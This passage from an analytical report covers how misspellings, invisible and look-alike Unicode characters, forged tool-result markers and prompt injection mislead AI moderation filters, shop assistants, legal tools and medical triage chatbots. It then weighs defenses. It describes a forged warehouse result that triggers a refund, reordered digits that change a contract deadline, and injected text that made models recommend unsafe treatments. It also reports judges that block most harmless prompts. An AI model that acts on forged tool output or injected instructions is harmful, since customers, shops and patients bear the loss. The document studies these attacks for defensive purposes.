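| 78.5% | 76.05% (WordPiece) | 2,150 | 597 | 2,985 |
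| 78.5% | 25.26% (BPE) | 2,150 | 198 | 991 |
| 22% | 76.05% (WordPiece) | 7,800 | 167 | 837 |

Spelling tricks do the most damage to a good filter, because a poor one already misses many correctly spelled hateful posts. An operator whose filter resembles the one in the last row should worry first about the 7,800 correctly spelled hateful posts that get through each day. For a filter like the one in the first row, disguised posts become the larger problem only if more than about a third of authors use a disguise.

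### Human review and appeals

A missed post harms the people it targets, and they can't count on a human moderator to step in first. On Twitch, AutoMod sends the messages it flags to the channel's moderators, but a message it misses goes straight into the chat, where the person it insults may be among the first to read it. Human review of flagged posts therefore can't catch an evasion. Somebody has to report the post, and in a live chat the damage may be done by then.

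Appeals also miss posts that a filter wrongly lets through, because there is no removal to appeal. A platform that judges its filter by how reviewers and appeals boards rule on flagged posts will learn about wrongful removals but hardly anything about evasion. Checking a random sample of the posts that the filter passed would fill this gap, but the platform would have to pay people to read many harmless messages.

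Reviewers who see a disguised post will usually understand it, but they may still disagree about whether it breaks the rules, which is the hardest part of the job. In Wang and colleagues' study, two people labeled each of 980 posts as hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context. Their agreement was only 0.333, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then had to reconcile the labels using written guidelines.

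### What a stricter filter costs

An operator who finds that disguised posts are getting through can lower the threshold at which the filter acts. The filter will then also act on more harmless posts that look like violations, which hurts the people who wrote them.

Shukla and colleagues found that AutoMod blocked up to 89.5 percent of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or to encourage. When they added slurs to hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, it removed every one. Both results suggest that AutoMod relies heavily on particular words, which would also explain why they found it brittle when they reworded messages without changing the meaning. Such a filter misses insults when the offensive word is disguised, and it also removes messages that explain why the word is insulting. Gröndahl and colleagues also found in 2018 that adding a swear word to "You are great" raised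 its toxicity score on Perspective from 0.03 to 0.82.

SelfGrader directly measures the trade-off between stopping attacks and allowing harmless prompts. When Zhang and colleagues removed the question about how benign a message was, the share of attacks that got through fell from 2.51 to 1.16 percent, but the share of harmless prompts that the judge blocked rose from 1.91 to 29.26 percent. On a set of programming exercises, that share reached 77 percent. QGuard, another guard in their comparison, stopped every attack by blocking nearly everything.

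On a real platform, a much smaller increase would cancel the benefit, because most posts are harmless. Suppose the 10,000 violating posts in the calculation are 1 percent of a million posts a day. A stricter setting that caught all 597 of the additional misses but flagged 0.1 percent more of the 990,000 harmless posts would wrongly remove 990. At an increase of about 0.06 percent, the number of wrongful removals would equal the number of additional misses caught. The platform has to decide whether one missed insult is worse than one wrongful removal, and it can't do that from evasion rates alone.

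Strict moderation also harms some users more than others. Since the models in SinoGlyphBench wrongly flagged more posts after the characters had changed, a filter may treat unusual writing as suspicious in itself. Language learners, people who mix scripts and people who type badly all write unusually without trying to hide anything. Filters that look for anomalies in the text carry a similar risk.

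Training on disguised examples is a more promising way to catch more disguised toxic text, provided some of the examples are harmless. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) presents KOTOX, a dataset that pairs toxic Korean sentences with neutral versions and gives both in plain and disguised spelling. Models trained on it became better at detecting disguised toxic text and did about as well as before on plain text. KOTOX avoids a flaw in the refusal training that Li and colleagues tried, in which every request in altered spelling was harmful. Including harmless disguised sentences gives a model some chance of learning that altered spelling doesn't itself make text toxic.

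## Customer service and legal advice

Customer-service assistants and legal tools process text from customers, sellers and opposing parties, who usually want a refund, a sale or a signature and may gain if the software makes a mistake. A disguised forum post, by contrast, does its harm when other members read it. A customer-service assistant may be able to move money itself, while a legal tool normally gives a summary or an answer that a person then relies on.

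### A refund based on a false tool result

Suppose a shop's AI assistant has two tools. One checks whether a returned item has reached the warehouse, and the other issues refunds. A customer who has kept a coat asks for a refund and adds text that imitates the first tool's output, stating that the warehouse has received the coat. If the model treats this text as a real result, it calls the refund tool.

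A customer can attempt this attack just by typing a message. Imitating the format of a tool result is easy if the shop uses an open model, because the model's template is public. Otherwise, it takes some guessing.

It is less certain whether the model's own check fails. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, forged tool results often worked on one model and never on the other. A guard model in front of the assistant may not help much. If it is trained to look for hidden instructions, it could pass the forgery, which is a false statement about a coat and doesn't have to contain an instruction.

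The third premise holds easily, because the message is in plain English with ordinary spelling. The shop has the most control over the fourth. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless to a chatbot without tools and dangerous to one that can change a database. Their defenses for models with tools include *least privilege* (giving a program only the permissions it needs), human approval and transaction logs. Not all of these defenses would stop this refund.

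| Check outside the model | Does it stop the coat refund? |
|---|---|
| The refund tool looks up the warehouse record itself | Yes, because the record shows no return |
| The tool refunds only the customer's own orders, to the original card | No, the coat is the customer's own order |
| The tool refunds each order once, up to the price paid | No, but it limits the loss to $240 |
| An employee approves every refund over $100 | Only if the employee checks the warehouse record |
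| A log records every tool call | No, but it shows that the assistant never looked up the return |

The first check works because the shop's software determines whether the coat has arrived, regardless of the model's conclusion from the conversation. This prevents a mistake Schwarz calls *trust inheritance*, in which one part of a system accepts another part's output without checking it. The employee in the fourth row can make the same mistake by reading only the assistant's summary, which would repeat the false claim.

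An approval threshold also doesn't catch refunds below it. Someone with 20 accounts who claims $90 on each would collect $1,800 without any employee seeing a request. The shop would need a limit on total refunds as well, or it could use the warehouse lookup instead.

That lookup would also stop a customer who falsely claims "I sent it back last week." The forged marker therefore adds risk mainly in shops that let the model decide on refunds from the conversation alone.

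However, permission checks don't protect against attacks that stop the assistant from calling a tool. On a marketplace, a seller could plant a false result showing that the customer has already received a refund. The assistant would then turn the customer away without calling the refund tool, so none of the checks would run. To prevent this, the software would have to look up the payment record before refusing a refund as well as before granting one.

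The coat example is only an illustration. The direct tests of forged control tokens, by Yang et al. and Zhan et al., didn't measure financial losses. The advice on permissions and on verifying tool output comes from general work on prompt injection and tool use. It should apply here because a check that ignores the model's conclusion doesn't depend on how the attacker misled the model.

### The cost of inflated messages

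A customer can also waste the shop's money by sending text that takes unusually many tokens. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang mention "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the operator's bill, and expensive loops of tool calls.

Agent software typically resends the whole conversation at every step, so the shop pays to process the same message repeatedly. Suppose an ordinary message takes 500 tokens and one padded with invisible characters takes 4,000. If handling the request takes ten model calls, at a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the ordinary message costs 1 cent and the padded one costs 8 cents. An attacker would have to start 3,000 such conversations to cost the shop as much as one false refund for the coat.

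The loss per message is small, and limits on tokens and model calls per customer would limit the total. Delays for other customers could be a bigger nuisance if many such messages arrive at once. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) at least doubled a translation model's processing time by making changes to the text that a reader can't see. They suggest that sending many such requests at once could slow down a hosted service, but they didn't test this.

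### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

An assistant can also harm a customer by giving wrong information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt. The chatbot, which nobody had attacked, gave him wrong information about bereavement fares, and he relied on it when he bought two flights.

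Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, so courts may rule differently.

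The tribunal's reasoning probably wouldn't help an attacker. Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance on the chatbot's statement, and a customer who forged the basis for such a statement could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on it. An honest customer misled by text planted by someone else would be in a much stronger position, although the tribunal didn't consider such a case.

### What the reviewer sees and what the model receives

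A lawyer reviewing a contract sees the *displayed* text, the shapes that a program draws on the screen. The file contains *encoded* text, a sequence of numbered characters, some of which are invisible and some of which control how others appear. A language model's tokenizer works on the encoded text. The displayed and encoded text normally agree, but Boucher and colleagues describe four ways to change the encoded text without a reader noticing any difference in the displayed text.

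Take the harmless clause "The buyer may cancel within 12 days of delivery." In the table, □ stands for an invisible character.

| Type of change | Displayed | Encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | cancel | can□cel |
| Look-alike character | cancel | "cancel" with a Cyrillic а in place of the Latin a |
| Reordering | 12 days | 21 days, with hidden marks that reverse the two digits on screen |
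| Deletion | 12 days | 125 days, with a control character that erases the 5 on screen |

Reordering marks have a legitimate use in documents that mix English with Arabic or Hebrew, because those two languages run from right to left and the document needs some way to set the direction. Deletion is the least practical of the four techniques, because most programs don't copy the erased characters along with the rest of the text, and many web browsers show visible traces of them.

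Invisible characters and look-alikes can cause the tokenizer to split a word into fragments, much as misspellings do. Reordering hardly depends on the tokenizer, since a model that read single characters would also receive 21 instead of 12. It exploits the difference between the text shown on the screen and the text stored in the file.

Boucher and colleagues tried such changes on eight models, including commercial services from Google and Microsoft. Every model was vulnerable to at least three of the four types. In one example, a payment instruction displayed the account number 1234, but its French translation gave the number as 4321.

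The test closest to contract review used a RoBERTa model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A reviewer asks much the same thing about a contract, for instance whether a clause allows the buyer to cancel. The attackers chose the answer they wanted for each pair of sentences and made up to five changes. They got it in up to 80 percent of attempts. (With no changes, they would have got it about a third of the time, because one of the three answers is the correct one.)

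In another test, five changes made a BERT model that picks out names give the wrong label the attackers wanted in up to 90.2 percent of attempts. The rate is this high partly because one mislabeled token in a sentence counted as a success. Invisible characters had no effect on this model, possibly because its tokenizer protects it by ignoring them.

### From clause search to a missed deadline

Legal tools often search before they summarize. A contract file or a set of court documents may be too long for the model, so the software picks out passages that match the question and sends only those. If a hidden character keeps a clause out of the search results, the model never receives that clause.

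Search engines proved easy to mislead. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) altered every article in the simplified English Wikipedia, then searched for the articles by their ordinary titles. On Elasticsearch, a widely used open-source search engine, each of the seven changes they tried raised the share of articles missing from the first page of results by 99 percentage points. Google's engine handled two kinds of invisible character but not a third, nor look-alike characters or reordering. The researchers say a party to a lawsuit could use such changes to make court disclosures, the documents it hands over to the other side, harder to find.

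They altered entire articles, but a party to a contract wouldn't need to change the whole document. Changing only the word "cancel" hides the clause from a search for that word, although a search for "delivery" would still find it. Some legal tools search by meaning instead of exact words, and these results don't directly apply to them. In a related finding, though, *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used invisible and look-alike characters to keep evidence from fact-checking software. The altered words were often names and main verbs, which carry much of a sentence's meaning.

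A reviewer might get different results by typing a word than by copying it from the contract. In the 2023 study, searching Elasticsearch with a copy of the altered title found the altered article about as reliably as in normal use for six of the seven changes. A reviewer who copies a defined term could therefore find every altered occurrence and miss the unaltered ones. Searching for both the typed and the copied term would be an easy way to notice the problem.

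The team also tested three summarizing models on 500 news articles after inserting characters throughout the text or replacing the letters with look-alikes. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, summaries of the altered articles scored between 0.03 and 0.16 on average against summaries of the originals.

But a low score doesn't always mean a bad summary, because two accurate summaries can use different words. In one pair with a score of 0.15, both summaries began with the same claim about a television series and then covered different points. Such a change would still be worrying in a contract summary, because a clause missing from fluent text is harder to notice than gibberish. The researchers describe an attack that would keep a chosen topic out of a summary, which would suit a party with something to hide, but they tested only the version that changes a summary as much as possible.

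Chatbots with web search had similar problems in 2023. Look-alike characters or reordering in a question changed nearly all of the sources cited by Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard, and invisible characters changed 18 to 37 percent of them. Newer products have since replaced both chatbots, so these figures are historical.

A small change can do the most damage when it alters a deadline. Suppose the buyer in the example clause asks an assistant how long they have to cancel. The contract displays 12 days, but the model receives 21. If the displayed number is binding, a buyer who cancels on day 15 is three days late.

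The model can also give a wrong deadline if the search step misses the clause. It should instead answer that it found no deadline, or ask for more information. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models assumed the missing details 41.1 percent of the time and answered without saying so. That experiment wasn't about hidden text, but it suggests why a model could confidently give a wrong date when a clause is missing.

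Working out a date takes several steps, such as finding the delivery date, adding the days and perhaps skipping holidays. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typing errors hurt performance more on multi-step tasks than on simple classification. At the highest error rate, Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell from around 40 to around 27 percent. OLMo models, which are trained mainly on English, lost less than 10 points on a multilingual classification task at the same rate. The errors tested were random and very heavy, so changes to a contract would normally do less damage unless someone had placed them deliberately.

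### Tests on legal tasks

A brief search found no published test of invisible or look-alike characters in contract review. The results above come from translation, news summaries and encyclopedia articles, so applying them to contracts requires guessing how similar the tasks are.

The closest legal study is not specific to tokenization attacks. Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, altered characters and words in legal texts and gave them to two Gemini Flash models and two small Llama models. The models remained vulnerable to these changes across languages. The study covers visible errors more than hidden ones, and the models it tested are much less capable than those of 2026.

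Models also make many legal errors without any attack. On LEXam, a set of questions from law exams, accuracy was often below 50 percent. When asked whether a clause in a company's terms of service was fair, models tended to give neutral or positive answers. A company might therefore not need to disguise an unfair clause, so if such a model misses one, there is less reason to blame a tokenizer attack.

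Other legal experiments changed the wording. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) inserted short strings into terms of service to mislead a classifier that looks for unfair clauses. Companies that write such terms have a motive to try this, but the inserted strings are visible, and the method mostly exploits the classifier's weights. *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems* (2023) replaced important words with near-synonyms, which, like paraphrasing, isn't an attack on tokenization. Models predicting court judgments did drastically worse on the altered text.

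Lou and Shin studied accidental errors rather than attacks. They argue that legal benchmarks use questions that lawyers have already organized, whereas people without a lawyer leave out facts, bury the important ones and make spelling mistakes. When they degraded a sample of LEXam questions in two ways that imitate such writing, three models did worse. We can infer little about attackers from this, but it suggests that odd spelling is as poor a sign of bad intent in a legal service as on a forum.

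Criminals have used invisible characters against email filters. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put the characters inside web addresses to get past the security checks in Microsoft's Office 365. Boucher and colleagues mention sextortion emails from around the same time that used them against spam filters. In legal work, the well-known failures are court filings with case citations that a language model made up, and those errors don't require anybody to tamper with a document.

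### Whether a hidden change leads to harm

In the refund case, the customer needs the assistant to read the false tool result correctly, whereas a party that hides a clause in a contract wants the legal tool to misread or miss text that a person could easily read. The target is the person who relies on the tool to check the contract.

The opposing party often writes the contract or supplies the documents, which gives it the access an attack needs. It may not know which tool the other side uses, whereas the attackers in the 2021 experiments could query the model as often as they liked. But an opponent can often buy the same commercial tool and practice on it. Changes chosen for their effect on Google's translation service also worked fairly well on Microsoft's, and the changes in the 2023 search tests required no knowledge of the search engine.

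The second premise depends mostly on whether the tool cleans the text before tokenizing it, since normalization and filtering can remove many of these characters. Printing and scanning the contract removes them all, though the scanning software may still confuse look-alikes or misread a digit in a deadline. In the 2021 tests, turning the text into a picture and reading it back stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2 percent. A legal tool could keep the original text, compare it with the version read from the picture, and show the reviewer each difference.

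The third premise is the easiest one here, because the displayed page is normal and a person can read it.

Harm then depends on whether anybody reads the contract itself. A lawyer who reads all of it will see "12 days" and should notice that the summary gives a different number, but one who relies on the summary because the contract is 200 pages long may not. According to Lou and Shin, about three quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer, and these people are less able to spot a wrong answer. An assistant that quotes the clause and links to it on the displayed page would at least let them compare the two, provided it shows the original page and not just the text the model received.

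## Medical triage

Unusual tokens in a triage message are more likely to be accidental than deliberate. The writer is usually the patient, who may come to harm if the software misreads the message, whereas a party that hides a clause in a contract gains if the legal tool misses it. People who are ill, frightened or writing in a second language also make plenty of spelling mistakes.

### Under-triage and over-triage

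A triage system decides how soon a patient needs care, and where. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa et al., 2026) describes telephone triage, in which a nurse reads a short note and chooses between an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment and self-care at home. A single detail can change the decision. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage systems that patients use directly, a user needs emergency care if they report weakness on one side of the body, but may need only brief self-care advice if they had skipped a meal and recovered quickly.

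*Under-triage* means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, which can delay life-saving treatment. *Over-triage* means recommending more urgent care than necessary. It mostly wastes time and money, but it can also hurt other patients by crowding emergency departments, which is associated with delays and worse outcomes. A system that sent everyone to the hospital would never under-triage anyone, so an evaluation has to report both errors.

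### Errors on ordinary messages

Chatbots recommend both too little and too much care even without an attack. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and had it choose one of four levels of urgency. The tool recommended too little care in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6 percent) and too much in 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed only home care (64.8 percent).

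The first figure comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke, none of the tool's 128 responses under-triaged the case.

The answer format of a test can also affect the measured rate of under-triage. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models one version of the same four emergencies. Under-triage was 17 percent with the original instructions, which required a letter from A to D. With a patient-style message, it was 50 percent when the models answered in free text and 21 percent when they answered with a letter. In every free-text error, the model recommended seeing a doctor the same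 day, which the models scoring the answers rated one level below an emergency.

In July 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues) tested three consumer chatbots on 150 questions about breathing problems. Of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. The researchers asked every question twice with identical wording, and the clinical advice was inconsistent for 6 to 15 percent of questions, depending on the chatbot. A study of typos has to subtract this variation, or it will overstate their effect.

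### Who would attack a triage service

A patient who wants to be seen sooner has little reason to attack the tokenizer, because falsely reporting chest pain is easier and also works on human nurses.

Someone who wants advice about a restricted drug has more reason to try a tokenization attack, since altered spelling can weaken a model's refusals. But the model may not refuse even without an attack. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 36 conversations about opioids without any attack, and 10 contained mildly inappropriate recommendations at the final follow-up. Someone who already has the drug can come to harm immediately by following bad advice, whereas someone without it normally has to obtain it through a prescriber and a pharmacist first.

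A third party could plant instructions in a referral letter, web page or medical record that a triage system reads. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that such instructions could make a poorly secured system reveal confidential patient data. These attacks may exploit the tokenizer, because attackers can forge control tokens or hide instructions in invisible characters. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* mentions the use of invisible characters.

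#### A trial of injected medical advice

Lee and colleagues tested whether injected text could make models recommend unsafe treatments. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant patient with nausea, and tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each conversation had six turns. In the third turn, a program added an instruction to the patient's message, sometimes with invented research to support it. They counted the attack as successful if the model gave the unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn.

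Models gave bad advice in 102 of 108 conversations with the attack (94.4 percent) and in 4 of 108 without it. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice was still present in the sixth turn. The researchers then tried one scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant patient, on three larger models. A refined version of the attack succeeded in all five attempts on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

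Lee and colleagues didn't test attacks on tokenization. If anything, their result suggests that an attacker wouldn't need one, since all but 6 of the 108 main attempts succeeded without one.

Getting access is a bigger obstacle. In the test on the larger models, the attacker controls code in the patient's browser, for example through a compromised extension, and changes the message before it reaches the model. An attacker with that much control could probably change the answer on the patient's screen directly, without fooling the model. It would be more realistic to plant the injection in a document that the service retrieves. Several scenarios promoted red ginseng, which would give a dishonest supplement seller a plausible motive. The attack worked in all 45 conversations in that category.

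### Typos, extra spaces and tone

The best-known study of accidental changes is *The Medium is the Message*, by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025). They took questions from cancer patients and posts to a medical forum on Reddit, and changed them in nine ways that should not affect treatment. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered each version three times. The smaller Llama model also labeled all the answers for whether they recommended managing at home, visiting a clinician, or getting a test or other clinical resource.

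The next table shows how altering a message affected advice on whether to manage at home. The first column of figures shows how often the advice changed, and the second shows how often it wrongly changed to self-care, judged against clinicians' answers. Both are in percentage points above the rate found by submitting the unaltered message again.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to self-care |
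|---|---|---|
| Colorful language ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks for periods | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

These figures don't suggest that tokenization is the main cause. Exclamation marks leave every word intact, yet they changed the advice about as often as typos did. Capital letters usually change the tokens of nearly every word, and they had the smallest effect. Colorful language had the largest, although it mostly adds words around the symptoms instead of altering the symptoms themselves. Typos also caused the fewest wrong changes to self-care, so many of the changes they caused must have been harmless or in the other direction. (The margins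 of error are wide enough that the order of the middle rows means little.)

The study is a weak test of misspelled or split clinical terms, however, because it placed the errors at random. It inserted or replaced letters at 3 percent of positions, so an eight-letter word such as "wheezing" had about a 78 percent chance (0.97⁸) of staying unchanged. Extra spaces, at 1.5 percent of positions, would split such a word only about 10 percent of the time. Typos that always fell in the most important symptom could do much more damage.

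Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis in simulated conversations, using more than 1,300 cases. Accuracy fell by 5.2 to 9.1 points for every kind of change and format. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, and swapping the patient's gender lowered it by 7.4 to 7.7. Tokenization is hard to square with such similar losses from such different changes, so something else about the altered versions may have been responsible.

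*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or the writing style changed but the clinical content did not. However, *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) notes that language models handle slang and typos better than earlier language software did. The models in Gourabathina's study are also much less capable than those of 2026, so its percentages may not apply to current products.

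### Drug names

Drug names are long and unusual, and tokenizers often split them. *MedEIR* (2025) reports that one general-purpose tokenizer splits "ibuprofen" into [ib, ##up, ##ro, ##fen] and "amoxicillin" into [am, ##ox, ##ici, ##llin], while a tokenizer built for medicine keeps both names whole.

If a model has always received "ibuprofen" as the same four tokens, it can learn what that sequence means, so splitting a name isn't necessarily a problem. The model is more likely to misinterpret a drug name that was rare in its training data, or a misspelling that produces a token sequence absent from that data. *Infusing clinical knowledge into tokenisers for language models* (2024) proposes adding tokens based on medical concepts, since certain word parts are typical of drugs and others of diseases.

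Models rely heavily on the parts of a drug's name. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about invented drug names that joined a made-up beginning to a real ending, such as "dimicillin". The models often treated these drugs as real and described effects that matched the ending. Some accepted "tablecillin" as a drug. The models made these mistakes much less often when the ending was also made up.

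The researchers then replaced the beginning, the ending or both in the names of 653 real drugs. In a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 206 of the drugs mainly by the ending of the name and 157 by the whole name. It did not reliably recognize another 250.

This tendency can help with a misspelled drug name, because a model given "anpicillin" can still infer that it is probably an antibiotic. But drugs with the same ending can differ in important ways, and Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed one drug's properties to another. A patient who misspells the beginning of a name could therefore get a fluent answer about the wrong drug.

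The tokenizer doesn't appear to explain this behavior. Mo and colleagues found no significant link between the behavior and how three models with 7 billion weights tokenized the names. A tokenizer may also have no separate token for a meaningful ending. The tokenizer in the *MedEIR* example splits "-cillin" across two pieces of "amoxicillin".

### Separating tokens from wording

A typo changes both the text and its tokens, so a study that only adds typos can't show which change matters. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) instead scores how badly a tokenizer splits a text and tests whether the score is related to a model's performance. But badly split words tend to be rare, and a model may do worse on them simply because it has learned less about them.

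A controlled experiment would use the same patient messages in five versions:

| Version | Wording | Tokens of clinical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Original, asked again | Same | Same |
| Clinical terms in non-canonical tokens | Same | Different |
| Different tone, clinical terms untouched | Different | Same |
| Typos in ordinary words only | Different | Same |
| Typos in clinical terms | Different | Different |

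Splitting "wheezing" into different tokens without changing its spelling tests whether tokenization alone can cause triage errors. It can if the new split changes the model's advice more often than repeating the original prompt does. If only typos in "wheezing" change the advice that often, the altered letters matter more than the unfamiliar split.

The third and fourth versions test the rival explanation that the model reacts to the patient's manner. Typos in ordinary words make a patient look just as careless but leave the words for the symptoms intact. If they change the advice as often as typos in clinical terms do, broken clinical terms can't be the main reason.

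The experiment needs a model that accepts token identifiers as input. The researchers would have to choose splits about as severe as those that typos cause, since random tokenization can lower accuracy by itself if it is severe enough. They would also have to compare the identifiers before running the third and fourth versions, because many tokenizers encode a word differently at the start of a message than after a space.

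None of the medical studies above ran this full comparison, but there is some evidence on the third version. Ramaswamy and colleagues added statements in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, this raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. The wording of the symptoms presumably stayed the same, so a reassuring remark can change triage without breaking up any clinical term.

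Another possible cause is the order of the information. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient. Evidence given after the patient's main complaint did not improve the models' triage. If that is typical, a typo in the opening complaint could matter more than the same typo later, so an experiment should keep the typo's position fixed.

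### Missed cases per 10,000 contacts

Even a small shift toward self-care can matter to a large service. Suppose a service handles 10,000 contacts, of which 5 percent are urgent, and wrongly sends 8 percent of the urgent patients to self-care. It then misses 40 of 500 urgent cases. Now suppose that 30 percent of urgent messages contain serious spelling errors, and that these errors raise the miss rate by 4 percentage points. All these rates are invented. The number of additional misses is

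10,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.04 = 6

The total rises from 40 to 46, or by 15 percent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented assumptions | Missed without errors | Additional misses |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 6 |
| 60% of urgent messages have errors | 40 | 12 |
| The shift is 1 point | 40 | 1.5 |
| 10% of contacts are urgent | 80 | 12 |

The second row may be the most important, because a patient who can hardly breathe probably types worse than one asking about a mild cough. If urgent messages contain more errors than others, an average over all messages will understate the harm.

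The service could compensate by making the system more cautious. If the change also sent 1 percent of the 9,500 non-urgent patients to an emergency department, it would cause 95 unnecessary visits to prevent at most six additional missed emergencies. The service might still accept that, since missing one can be fatal.

### Clinician review and regulation

Clinicians who review only the cases marked urgent won't find patients the system wrongly told to stay home, just as forum moderators who review only flagged posts won't find the ones the filter missed. Checking a random 5 percent of self-care decisions would find, on average, two or three of the 46 missed cases in the example. That could help a service estimate its error rate over time, but it would leave most of the missed cases unreviewed.

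The system can also ask the patient questions. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60 percent of the free-text answers to the four emergencies made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report. A question such as "Are you wheezing?" lets a patient who typed "wheezng" confirm the symptom, and it puts the correct spelling into the conversation.

Janiszewski and colleagues, who work for a company that developed such a system, limit the model's role further. Their software makes the model choose one of the guidelines that telephone nurses use and answer its questions, and the guideline then determines the level of care. They report 95 percent accuracy, compared with 47 percent for a model that decides directly. Using a guideline could make the advice depend less on a patient's tone, although the model could still misread a symptom and answer a question wrongly.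 Xiao and colleagues conclude that the consumer chatbots they tested shouldn't make emergency triage decisions on their own.

Lee and colleagues write that US and European rules focus on bias and normal operating conditions, and don't require medical models to withstand deliberate attacks. They cite no regulation for this, so it is best read as their opinion. They want regulators to require tests with simulated attacks before these models are used with patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health tools may need safety evaluations before release, much as medical devices do. To cover spelling errors, such an evaluation would have to include misspelled messages about emergencies and report under-triage separately, because an average over all messages could hide it.

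## Defenses at the input and in the choice of tokenizer

A defense that changes or rejects unusual text affects the patient who types "wheezng" as well as the attacker who types "lwoer". A few defenses make one kind of attack impossible without affecting ordinary text, as re-encoding does for non-canonical tokens. Most only make attacks less likely to work, so an operator has to weigh the attacks they stop against the harmless messages they damage or block.

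### Unicode normalization

Unicode has four standard normalization forms. NFC and NFD remove only differences between *canonically equivalent* characters, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020) defines as representing the same abstract character. NFKC and NFKD also remove some visible differences, such as that between full-width Ａ and ordinary A.

NFKC converts a word written in full-width or circled letters to ordinary letters, so the tokenizer produces the same tokens as for the ordinary word. It does not correct misspellings, replace a Cyrillic а with a Latin a, or remove most invisible characters.

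NFKC also removes differences that matter. It turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so "10⁶ units" becomes "106 units". It replaces ½ with a 1, a slash and a 2, so "1½ tablets" becomes "11⁄2 tablets". It can also break a line of code that checks for full-width letters, because it changes the letter written in the check. NFC is much safer for ordinary text, but it stops hardly any disguises.

Normalization can undo another defense, which escapes a typed control marker by replacing its characters with full-width ones. NFKC changes them back, so if the tokenizer normalizes before it searches for markers, the escaped text can become a control token again. Yang and colleagues included full-width and normalized spellings in their audit, and tests of marker filters should include them too.

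### Invisible characters

Software has to delete most invisible characters in a separate step. Removing the one inside "can□cel" restores the word and its usual tokens. This step can matter a great deal for a guard, because the target may understand the message even with the invisible characters in it. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many language models still performed well on text with several times as many invisible characters as visible ones.

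Some invisible characters are part of correct spelling. Persian uses one inside words to keep two letters from joining, several Indian scripts use others to control a letter's shape, and emoji use one to combine several people into a family. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Consortium, 2023) allows such characters in identifiers (names for accounts or variables) only in limited contexts. A filter could likewise keep them between Persian letters and delete them between Latin ones, where they are rarely needed.

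A tool that finds reordering marks should show the reviewer how the displayed text differs from the stored text, rather than delete the marks. If a legal tool deletes them from a contract that displays 12 days but stores 21, the model still receives 21, and the sign of tampering is gone.

### Look-alike letters

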